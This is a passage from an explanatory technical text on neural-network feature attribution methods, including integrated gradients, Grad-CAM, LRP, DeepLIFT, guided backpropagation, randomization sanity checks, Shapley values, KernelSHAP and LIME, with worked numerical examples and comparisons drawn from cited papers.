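A computer approximates the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. With five steps, it would compute slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 at α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the scores would be 0.4 each and sum to 0.8. With 25 steps, they would be 0.48 each and sum to 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the sum with the difference in output and adding steps if the two are not close. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the error within 5%, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

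Because the scores sum to a known total, people can state them as proportions. For one molecule, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of atoms joined by a bond contributed 46% of a network's prediction and all other pairs −3%. The method also helped them find a fault in a related network. Atoms with different neighbours were getting identical scores because the network's design did not combine information about atoms with information about their bonds.

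### The axioms and the choice of path

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for the method from axioms, which are properties that they think any attribution should have. They chose this route because experiments couldn't separate a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. Besides completeness, they use these:

- Sensitivity (in a narrower sense than above): if the input and baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient fails here because of saturation. A companion axiom gives a score of zero to any feature on which the function doesn't depend.
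- Implementation invariance: two networks that return the same output for every input get the same attributions, however differently their layers work. Derivatives satisfy this automatically, whereas LRP and DeepLIFT do not.
- Linearity: if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- Symmetry: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in both the input and the baseline, they get equal scores.

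None of these axioms alone singles out integrated gradients. For instance, *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that SmoothGrad and SHAP also satisfy implementation invariance. All the axioms except symmetry hold for any path from the baseline to the input, including curved ones. In the small function, suppose x1 rises from 0 to 1 before x2 moves. The output reaches 1 while x2 is still 0, so the attribution is (1, 0). Raising x2 first gives (0, 1), and both attributions are complete. The straight line treats the features alike, and Sundararajan and colleagues prove that it is the only single path that always preserves symmetry.

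The restriction to a single path matters because averages over several paths can also satisfy all the axioms. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, the smaller value. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can change, the approach behind Shapley values, gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective". The axioms narrow the choice of method, but the final choice depends on which comparison the user wants.

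Researchers have also questioned the straight-line path because it brings in every part of a photograph at the same rate, including fine texture and noise. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proposes a path that adds the image's broad structure first and the detail later. It ranks the image's components with singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a grid of numbers into simpler patterns. The path keeps completeness and a weaker form of symmetry. If a classifier returns the same output for an image and its mirror image, the heatmap is mirrored as well.

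Kim and colleagues compared paths using DiffID, a test that adds pixels in order of their scores, then removes them in the same order, and takes the difference between the resulting confidence levels. With the ResNet18 network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the straight path got 0.159, the new path 0.342, and gradient times input 0.104. They note that the mathematics behind their path doesn't guarantee more faithful scores, and in a pilot study on text the path gave no such advantage.

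### The choice of baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal. A low output alone isn't enough, because tiny, deliberate changes could make a photograph of a microscope score zero for "elephant", and those changes would then distort the attribution. For text, they use all-zero embeddings as the baseline. These don't correspond to any actual text, but the researchers argue that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

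A black baseline image meets both conditions, but the formula multiplies by xi − x′i, so a pixel that matches the baseline scores 0 even if it affects the network's output. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) gives the example of diabetic eye disease, where dark lesions on the retina can receive zero importance against a black baseline.

In one of the original demonstrations, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black baseline on retinal images and found positive scores around the edges of lesions and negative scores inside. They concluded that the network focused on the boundary. That may be right, but a black baseline also shrinks the scores of dark pixels, so the contrast in the heatmap partly reflects the baseline. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into two factors,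 the distance from the baseline and the accumulated gradients. Examining each factor would show whether a pixel scores low because it matches the baseline or because the network ignores it.

Changing the baseline can also change the relative attributions of the features. In the small function, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) changes the attribution at (1, 1) from (0.5, 0.5) to about (0.17, 0.33), so x2 now gets twice as much as x1. The total halves because the output at the new baseline is already 0.5.

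Kim and colleagues also tested Blur Integrated Gradients on photographs. This method starts from a blurred copy of the photograph instead of a black image. With ResNet18 on ImageNet, its DiffID was 0.312, about twice the 0.159 of ordinary integrated gradients. The improvement can't be attributed to the baseline alone, because the method also follows a different path, along which the image gradually sharpens. The higher score also doesn't make the blurred copy the correct baseline in general, because comparing with it measures what the detail adds, while comparing with a black image measures what the whole picture contributes.

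### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM computes gradients with respect to values inside the network instead of the input pixels. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers slide small pattern detectors across an image. Each detector produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing where and how strongly its pattern occurs. In late layers, the patterns can be object parts such as ears or wheels.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start with the gradient of a category's score y with respect to every cell of every map in the last convolutional layer. They average the gradient over the Z cells of map k to get one weight for the map, then add up the weighted maps:

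αk = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Ak(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σk αk × Ak(i, j)).

Suppose a map for pointed ears has a weight of 0.5 for "cat" and a map for floppy ears has a weight of −0.2. A cell with activations of 4 and 3 scores 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The final step sets negative totals to 0 because Selvaraju and colleagues want only evidence in favour of the category.

Grad-CAM multiplies each activation by a weight, which resembles applying gradient times input to a late layer. In networks that average each map and feed the averages into a linear output, the weighted maps divide the category score exactly among their cells, before the final step removes the negative ones. In other networks, the weights are only a local approximation, and the heatmap's values don't add up to a fixed total. Averaging the gradient over a map also loses information, because a pattern that counts for the category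 in one corner and against it in another may get a weight near 0.

Grad-CAM's heatmap is coarse. For the networks in the original paper, it has 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the photograph. It can show that the network relied on the cat and not on the dog beside it, but not which of the cat's stripes mattered. It locates objects better than the plain gradient, though. On the same network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM had an error rate of 56.5% for the top category, compared with 61.1% for boxes drawn from the plain gradient. Grad-CAM needs a layer with a spatial layout, so it can't explain Alex's score, which comes from a network whose six inputs have no positions.

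### Cost, access and what the label means

The methods differ in where they read the gradient, and this determines most of their cost.

| Method | Where it reads the gradient | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | the real input | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | the real input | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | noisy copies of the input | about 50 | about 50 |
| Integrated gradients | points between baseline and input | usually 20 to 300 | usually 20 to 300 |
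| Grad-CAM | a late layer, at the real input | 1 | 1, part of the way |

The larger numbers are manageable for a single image. Kim and colleagues measured about one second per image for 200 steps of integrated gradients on a recent Nvidia chip. Access is often a stricter limit than computing time, because all five methods need the network's weights and internal calculations, so nobody can run them on a service that returns only answers.

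SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both run the network on altered versions of the input, so they involve perturbation in the ordinary sense of the word. A method is called gradient-based because it uses the network's gradients rather than its outputs, even if it also alters the input. This distinction doesn't always correspond to a difference in results, since under certain conditions SmoothGrad matches C-LIME, a surrogate method that uses only outputs.

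Integrated gradients may rely on images unlike those the network was trained on. With a black baseline, the method computes gradients on darkened versions of a photograph and includes them in the final scores. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust tests that alter pixels for a similar reason, since a network may respond oddly to images unlike anything in its training data.

The label "gradient-based" covers both methods that measure sensitivity and methods that apportion the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides gradient methods into four groups: plain gradients, integrated gradients, methods that also distribute the bias terms, and post-processing to remove noise. It puts gradient times input in the first group because that method needs only one backward pass. If methods are grouped by what they try to measure, however, gradient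 times input belongs with integrated gradients, which Nielsen and colleagues describe as a smoother version of it.

### Language models and transformers

Researchers developed most of these methods on image networks. Applying them to language models is more complicated because each generated token is a separate output with its own attribution. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their test randomly blanks out input tokens, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be kept. If the scores are good, the model's predictions should change little.

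An earlier version of the test let each method keep a different number of tokens. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 on average and the three gradient methods about 20, so random scores did better. Huang and Chan rescaled the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share. Averaged over five datasets, the gradient methods then beat random scores by 0.07 to 0.10 on both models and differed from one another by less than 0.01. In the reverse test, where removing high-scoring tokens should cause a large change, they beat random scores on only one of the two models.

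Most methods, including ones that don't use gradients, did better than random only when more than half of the tokens were kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the top tokens badly. The comparison may also be unfair to integrated gradients, which they ran with 16 steps to save memory. That is fewer than the usual minimum of 20, and far fewer than the translation network needed.

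Part of the difficulty may come from the transformer, the architecture behind these language models and many recent image models. In a ReLU network, the gradient-times-input products and the contributions of the bias terms add up to the output. At (1, 1) in the small function, the products are 0 and the output comes entirely from the constant 1. Transformers also multiply quantities that both depend on the input. For a product u × v, gradient times input assigns u × v to each factor, so the attributions add up to twice the output.

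*LibraGrad* (2024) attributes the weak performance of gradient methods on transformers to imbalances in gradient flow, which prevent attributions from adding up to the model's output. The method corrects these imbalances by removing some paths in the backward pass and rescaling others. It leaves the forward pass unchanged, but the values it computes at the input are no longer the model's derivatives. In experiments on eight architectures, it improved gradient-based methods on measures of faithfulness, completeness and agreement with object outlines.

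## Propagation rules and whether they count as gradients

Integrated gradients handles flat regions of a function by combining gradients from many altered inputs. Propagation-rule methods use one backward pass, like the plain gradient, but change what each unit passes to the units below it. Some of these changes don't affect the scores, while others produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the category they are meant to explain.

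### Relevance propagation through one layer

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. LRP's backward pass starts with the score f(x) as the output's relevance. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed into it, in proportion to how much each contributed to its total input.

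Let xi be the value of a lower unit i, and wij the weight on its connection to a higher unit j. Unit i contributes zij = xi × wij, and unit j's total zj is the sum of all such contributions plus its bias. Under the epsilon rule, unit j passes down

Ri←j = Rj × zij / (zj + ε × sign(zj)),

where Rj is the relevance of unit j and sign(zj) is 1 or −1. Unit i adds up the shares it gets from all the units above it, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the input.

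Suppose a unit has a relevance of 10, input contributions of 6 and −2, and a bias of 1, so its total is 5. If we leave out ε, the first input gets 6/5 × 10 = 12 and the second gets −2/5 × 10 = −4. The remaining 2 goes to the bias and is not propagated further.

Adding the small positive number ε keeps the shares bounded when the total is close to 0, but it absorbs some of the relevance. Without ε, if the contributions were 6 and −5.99 and there were no bias, the total would be 0.01 and the first input would get 600 times the unit's relevance.

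In the small function, 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), the ReLU's value at (1, 1) is 0, so the whole score comes from the output's bias of 1. The ReLU unit gets a relevance of 0 and propagates none to the inputs, so epsilon-LRP gives (0, 0), the same as gradient times input.

This result assumes that the bias keeps its share. Bach and colleagues also allow the analyst to redistribute that share among the unit's inputs, in which case the ReLU unit receives the full 1. Each of its inputs then gets −1/−1 × 1 = 1, and its bias gets −1. Splitting that −1 equally between the two inputs leaves (0.5, 0.5).

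Both versions count as LRP because Bach and colleagues define it by a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. The main one is that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. They show that this constraint alone doesn't make the scores meaningful. A rule that divides the score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution preserves the total, but gives every feature the same sign as the prediction. Alex's debts would then count in favour of approval just because the overall score was positive.

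Another variant, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them by α and β. With α = 1 and β = 0, it ignores negative contributions and is called the z+ rule. In the example above, the first input would get 6/7 × 10, or about 8.6, and the second would get nothing.

### DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation

DeepLIFT needs a baseline. It runs the network on both the baseline and the input and records every unit's value each time. For the small function, with baseline (0, 0), the values are:

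| | At (0, 0) | At (1, 1) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total entering the ReLU | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Value of the ReLU | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Output | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with a ratio, the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. Shrikumar and colleagues call this ratio a multiplier. Here it is −1/−2 = 0.5, although the slope at the actual input is 0. Multipliers combine along a route as slopes do, and for a weighted sum they are the weights. The route from x1 to the model's output has a multiplier of −1 × 0.5 × −1 = 0.5, and x1 has changed by 1, so its score is 0.5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for x2. DeepLIFT's scores are therefore (0.5, 0.5), which satisfy completeness and match those from integrated gradients.

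The rescale rule also removes the jump in gradient times input for max(0, x − 10). At x = 10.01, with a baseline of 0, DeepLIFT gives x a score of 0.01, which is the entire output. When a unit's total is very close to its baseline value, the ratio becomes numerically unstable, so the method uses the ordinary slope instead. For min(x1, x2), the rule gives all the credit to the smaller input, as integrated gradients does. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which treats positive and negative contributions separately.

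Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues proposed in 2014, is much simpler. It runs the ordinary backward pass but sets any negative signal that arrives at a ReLU to 0. It uses no baseline and doesn't preserve the total as it passes scores back through the layers. People liked it because its heatmaps of photographs are crisper than the speckled ones from the plain gradient.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that discarding negative signals can hide evidence against a category. It can also hide evidence for one. At (0.2, 0.2), the small function rises with a slope of 1 in each input. Each slope is the product of two weights of −1, one above the ReLU and one below it. Guided backpropagation discards the −1 from above when it reaches the ReLU, so it returns (0, 0).

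### Rewriting the rules as gradients

These procedures look quite different on paper. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove that epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT's rescale rule are both ordinary backward passes with one substitution. The chain rule multiplies the weights and the slopes of the nonlinear functions along each route, then adds up the routes. The two methods keep the weights and replace the slopes. If h is the nonlinear function, z the total it receives and z0 the total it receives at the baseline, the substitutions are:

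| Method | Factor used at each nonlinearity | Its value in the small function at (1, 1) | Final multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | slope of h at z | 0 | input |
| Epsilon-LRP | h(z) / z | 0 / −1 = 0 | input |
| DeepLIFT (rescale) | (h(z) − h(z0)) / (z − z0) | −1 / −2 = 0.5 | input minus baseline |

A programmer can get either method by overriding the derivative of the nonlinear function in standard software, which takes a few lines of code. The table also shows when the methods agree:

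- Epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input if every nonlinearity in the network is a ReLU. The network may have biases, as long as each total includes them, as in the rule above.
- Epsilon-LRP equals DeepLIFT with an all-zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity returns 0 when it receives 0, as ReLU and tanh (an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1) do.

Both statements assume that ε is small enough to neglect, and that no unit multiplies two quantities that depend on the input.

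The first condition works because the graph of a ReLU is two straight lines that meet at the origin. The ratio h(z)/z is the slope of a line from the origin to a point on the graph, and for a ReLU that line runs along the graph, so the ratio equals the gradient. The second condition works because, without biases, an all-zero input makes every total in the network 0. The baseline terms in DeepLIFT's ratio are then 0, which leaves h(z)/z.

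The small function meets the first condition but, because it has biases, not the second. Epsilon-LRP therefore agrees with gradient times input on this function but not with DeepLIFT. At (0.2, 0.2), for instance, epsilon-LRP and gradient times input both assign 0.2 to each input. Sarpong and Commey list this equivalence only for ReLU networks without biases, which is stricter than necessary.

With other nonlinearities, the factors can differ greatly. At z = 2, the slope of tanh is about 0.07, but the ratio h(z)/z is about 0.48. The sigmoid is 0.5 at z = 0, so at z = 0.01 its ratio is about 50, while its slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to produce meaningful attributions for sigmoid networks because a few features received most of the relevance.

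DeepLIFT's scores can fail to add up to the change in output when a network multiplies units together. Ancona and colleagues give the example max(0, x1 − 1) × max(0, x2). At (2, 1), with an all-zero baseline, the output is 1. If the backward pass uses the ordinary gradient for the product, each input scores 1, so the scores sum to 2 instead of 1. In their experiments on networks without such products, DeepLIFT was usually close to integrated gradients. This makes sense because integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network along a path, while DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity and multiplies the averages together.

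### Gradient, decomposition or perturbation?

Whether epsilon-LRP is gradient-based thus depends on the network. In a ReLU image classifier, it gives the same scores as gradient times input, so a taxonomy that separates the two reflects their history. They are different methods in a sigmoid network. Ancona and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote that limits the gradient label to particular nonlinearities.

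The same condition limits where an old objection to LRP applies, namely that two networks computing the same function can get different scores. This can't happen with the epsilon rule in ReLU networks that meet the first condition, because gradient times input depends only on the function and the input. It can happen with other nonlinearities or other rules. There are many other rules, and Ancona and colleagues leave out RevealCancel and, as *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes, the αβ-rule, so their result doesn't make LRP as a whole gradient-based.

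Wang and colleagues classify LRP as decomposition-based and guided backpropagation as gradient-based. For ReLU networks, the formulas show nearly the reverse, since epsilon-LRP uses the true gradient and guided backpropagation deletes parts of it. "Decomposition-based" also describes a goal, dividing the output among the features. Integrated gradients has the same goal, but Wang and colleagues classify it as gradient-based. Epsilon-LRP doesn't always achieve this goal. It fails at (1, 1), for example, because the whole score stays with the bias.

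McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT "perturbation-based", which is partly justified because DeepLIFT also runs the model on a baseline input. But that run changes every feature at once. DeepLIFT never measures what happens when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, and the number of passes it needs doesn't grow with the number of features.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) groups LRP, DeepLIFT and the deconvolutional network (a forerunner of guided backpropagation) as "modified backpropagation" methods. This label describes the mechanism most accurately, but determining the scores also requires knowing the rule, the nonlinearities, the treatment of biases and, for DeepLIFT, the baseline.

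### Tests with random weights

If a heatmap explains what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the heatmap. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) based a test on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in stages, from the output to the input, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original. Inception v3, a large image classifier, took 17 stages. They also randomized single layers and, in a companion test, trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of the labels.

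The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's scores by Grad-CAM's. Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. A bird remained visible in their heatmaps after several stages of randomization, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar, but the ranking by signed score stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so the photograph remains visible in the heatmap regardless of what the network computes.

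Adebayo and colleagues also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, produces pictures much like those of guided backpropagation. They didn't test LRP or DeepLIFT. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested both in *When Explanations Lie* and found a bug in the original code that had kept the guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers changed. With the bug fixed, the maps still didn't change when only the last layer, which separates one category from another, was randomized.

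*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains the failure using a three-layer convolutional network with random weights and many pattern detectors. A detector is active only if its pattern resembles the image patch beneath it. The plain gradient adds up the active patterns with positive and negative weights, which cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation keeps only the positive weights, so it adds up many patterns that all resemble the patch, and their sum is close to the patch itself.

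Guided backpropagation approximately redraws the photograph, whichever category the map is meant to explain. On the order of a thousand small detectors (3 by 3 pixels in three colours) are enough for this approximation. The proof concerns random weights, but Nie and colleagues saw the same behaviour in VGG-16, a trained image network. For a picture of a tabby cat, its guided backpropagation maps for randomly chosen categories were almost the same as the map for its top category.

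### The convergence argument

Sixt and colleagues found a different fault in the z+ rule. Since the rule ignores negative contributions, each layer only ever mixes positive amounts of relevance, and repeated mixing evens them out. Take a network with two units, A and B, in every layer. A passes 70% of its relevance to the A below it and 30% to the B below it, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. Here is what happens to a relevance of 1 that starts entirely at A or entirely at B:

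| Layers down | Started at A (A, B) | Started at B (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.583, 0.417 | 0.556, 0.444 |

After three layers, the starting vector, which in a classifier represents the category to be explained, hardly affects the result. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of matrices without negative entries converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The last layers can then change only the heatmap's overall scale, not its pattern. Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each unit mixes relevance only with its neighbours.

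They measured this in the image networks VGG-16 and ResNet-50 by starting the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and computing the cosine similarity of the results, where 1 means identical proportions. Most of the altered rules reached at least 0.99. The z+ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one image were practically indistinguishable.

Two methods, plain LRP and DeepLIFT, didn't converge. Plain LRP (the epsilon rule without ε) is gradient times input in these networks, so Sixt and colleagues count it as gradient-based. DeepLIFT didn't converge because its positive and negative relevance can affect each other as they propagate down through the network. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative contributions cause convergence.

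Practitioners often combine rules, using the plain rule in the last layers and the αβ-rule in the convolutional ones. Sixt and colleagues found that changing VGG-16's weights changes the maps this combination produces, but mostly by brightening or dimming whole regions. The detail within a region stays the same because convergence begins where the αβ-rule is first applied.

### Objections to the tests

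Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), who include five of LRP's six inventors, reply in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. They start from a conflict between two kinds of test. When they blurred parts of an image in order of attribution score, guided backpropagation and several LRP variants predicted the effect on the output better than the plain gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients. But guided backpropagation ranks below all three of those methods in the randomization test.

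They attribute part of the conflict to the similarity index used to compare heatmaps. A method passes if its heatmaps before and after randomization are dissimilar. Two unrelated patches of noise are about as dissimilar as possible, so a method that returned fresh noise every time would get an ideal score. Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, so the test favours them.

The other part concerns the randomization, which starts at the top and so leaves the lower layers intact at first. If those layers don't respond to a pixel on the smooth surface of a lake, no weights above them can make the pixel matter, and a faithful heatmap should still show it as irrelevant. Binder and colleagues also randomized single layers of ResNet-34, where skip connections carry values around each layer unchanged. The category scores stayed correlated with the originals, so an accurate heatmap should also stay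 similar.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how much their heatmaps change. They are weaker objections to the results of Sixt and colleagues, whose cat and spaniel maps come from an intact network. The two groups also tested different versions of LRP. In their lake example, Binder and colleagues used the plain rule in the last layers and a milder preference for positive contributions in the layers below. Success with blurred patches also doesn't show that a method distinguishes categories. If a photograph contains one object, a map that highlights the object will predict the effect of blurring it, even if the map would look the same for every category.

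*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) changes the task instead of the similarity index. Each image combines two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and the network learns to label one and ignore the other. A good heatmap should highlight the labeled object and differ from the heatmap of a random network. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both pass this test, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

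This need not contradict the earlier failures. Networks trained on different tasks learn different lower-layer detectors, which guided backpropagation depends on. Two categories in the same network share these layers and differ mainly at the top, where guided backpropagation loses the distinction. It may therefore show which objects a network has learned to detect, but it's a poor guide to why the network chose one category over another.

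### Rules for transformers

Transformers break the conditions under which these rules preserve relevance. They normalize each token's activations using the mean and spread of those activations, and their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for every token, multiplies queries by keys, converts the results into weights with the softmax function, and uses the weights to average the values.

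One solution is to hold the attention weights and normalization statistics fixed at their values from the forward pass. Attention and normalization then become weighted sums, and the rules for ordinary layers apply. *Playing the Network Backward* describes two methods that do this, conservative propagation (Ali et al., 2022) and DAVE (Wróbel et al., 2026). DAVE is for image transformers, which split an image into square patches. It also averages over transformed copies of the image to remove the grid pattern that the patches leave in heatmaps.

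Fixing the attention weights misses some influence, because relevance then passes only through the values. Suppose the word "not" affects a language model's answer mainly by redirecting attention to another word. That influence passes through the queries and keys, so a method that fixes the weights assigns "not" no relevance for it. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) also propagates relevance through the softmax and the query-key products. To preserve total relevance at these products, a rule must divide each product's relevance between its two factors.

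Including the attention weights doesn't necessarily improve a heatmap. *Playing the Network Backward* replaced its fixed-weight rule with the ordinary gradient through the whole attention block in one image transformer, and the score for locating objects fell from 0.711 to 0.624. However, the paper had chosen the other settings to suit the fixed-weight version, and how well a heatmap locates an object is only indirect evidence of what the model used.

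Treating a quantity as constant in the backward pass sets its derivative to 0. Software can do this within an ordinary gradient calculation, but the result is not the gradient of the model. LibraGrad also alters the backward pass, so it belongs with the propagation rules despite its name.

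## Perturbation-based attribution: removal, Shapley values and local surrogates

Perturbation-based methods need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models that have no useful gradient, such as a collection of decision trees. The analyst alters the input, records the output for each altered version, and uses these outputs to score the input features. Methods differ in how they carry out each step.

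### Occlusion

Zeiler and Fergus introduced occlusion in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). To test whether an image classifier recognizes the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings, they slid a grey square across the photograph and recorded the probability the classifier assigned to the correct category at each position. For a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. With the face hidden and the ball still visible, the classifier's top category became "tennis ball".

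As a feature attribution, occlusion scores each feature by how far the output drops when that feature alone goes missing:

ai = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to its baseline value).

Take the small function, 1 − max(0, 1 − x1 − x2), at the input (1, 1) with the baseline (0, 0). If each feature is either present or set to zero, there are only four inputs to evaluate:

| Features present | Input | max(0, 1 − x1 − x2) | Output |
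|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x1 only | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| x2 only | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| both | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 |

Occlusion compares the last row with the two rows above it. Removing either x1 or x2 leaves the other, which is enough to keep the output at 1. Both scores are therefore 1 − 1 = 0, and the attribution is (0, 0).

The plain gradient gives the same scores because the function is flat around (1, 1). Occlusion removes one feature at a time entirely, but the output still doesn't change because the other feature is enough to maintain it. The same can happen with photographs if a network recognizes a car from either of two wheels and the occluding square covers only one at a time.

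### RISE

One remedy is to remove many parts at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this for photographs in four steps:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and mark each cell "keep" or "remove" with equal probability.
2. Stretch the grid to the size of the photograph, which softens the edges, and shift it by a random amount.
3. Darken the photograph wherever the grid has removed cells, run the network, and record the probability of the chosen category.
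4. After thousands of such masks, score each pixel by the average probability over the masks that kept it.

Written as a formula, the score is

score(pixel) = E[f(masked photograph) | the mask keeps the pixel],

where E stands for the average over random masks. (Masks with soft edges count in proportion to how much of the pixel they keep.) The coarse grid has two purposes. It reduces the number of possible masks, and it avoids the erratic outputs that scattered single-pixel changes can cause. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50. In one example, ResNet-50 had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep, and the heatmap for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep.

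In the small function, the output is 1 whenever x1 is present, so RISE gives x1 a score of 1, and likewise x2. A third feature that the function ignores would score 0.75, the average of all four outputs, because keeping it makes no difference. Since a pixel with no influence gets the average output rather than 0, only the differences between pixels' scores are informative.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested the scores by deleting pixels in order of importance and measuring the area under the curve of the network's confidence, where a smaller area is better. On ResNet-50, the area was 0.108 for RISE, 0.122 for LIME, 0.123 for Grad-CAM and 0.142 for a sliding grey square. The test somewhat favours RISE because it deletes pixels by setting them to a constant value, which is nearly what RISE does to compute its scores.

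### Shapley values

The Shapley value handles redundancy by averaging each feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. In the small function, whichever feature is added first accounts for the whole increase, so the attributions are (0.5, 0.5).

For the general formula, let v(S) be the value function, the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

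φi = Σ [|S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the proportion of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. For x1 in the small function, S can be empty or contain x2, and each case has a weight of 1/2:

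φ1 = 1/2 × (1 − 0) + 1/2 × (1 − 1) = 0.5.

Lloyd Shapley published the formula in 1953. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, popularized it for explaining models under the name SHAP. (Data Shapley uses it to divide credit among training examples.) They prove that, among explanations that add up one effect per feature, only the Shapley value has three properties:

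- Local accuracy: the scores and the starting value v(none) add up to the model's output, which amounts to completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input scores 0.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every set of other features, that feature's score doesn't fall.

This proof settles how to divide the total once v is known, but not how to define v(S). In the small function, v came from setting absent features to zero.

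### KernelSHAP

Alex's six features form 64 sets, which a computer can work through easily. Thirty features form more than a billion. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee propose for such cases, evaluates a sample of the sets and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's inputs are 1 for each feature that is present and 0 for each that is absent. Each set gets the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|)],

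where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values if the fit includes every set, and estimates of them otherwise. For Alex, a set of one or five features has a weight of about 0.17, while a set of three has about 0.03. The empty and full sets have infinite weight, so the linear model has to match the real model exactly at both.

In the small function, matching the empty set fixes the constant at 0, and matching the full set requires the two coefficients to sum to 1. Each of the other two rows of the table would be fitted exactly if its coefficient were 1. The two rows have equal weight, so the best fit sets both coefficients to 0.5.

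An analyst can estimate Shapley values with a regression or by averaging each feature's contribution over randomly drawn feature orders. The regression needs fewer runs of the model. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) compared the two methods on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100, and found the regression much more accurate.

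### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), also fits a linear model to altered inputs, but with different weights. It first divides the input into pieces that a person can recognize, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. An altered version z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which pieces remain. The software deletes the missing words or greys out the missing patches to get a real input z, runs the model on it, and records f(z). It then looks for the simple model g that minimizes

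Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

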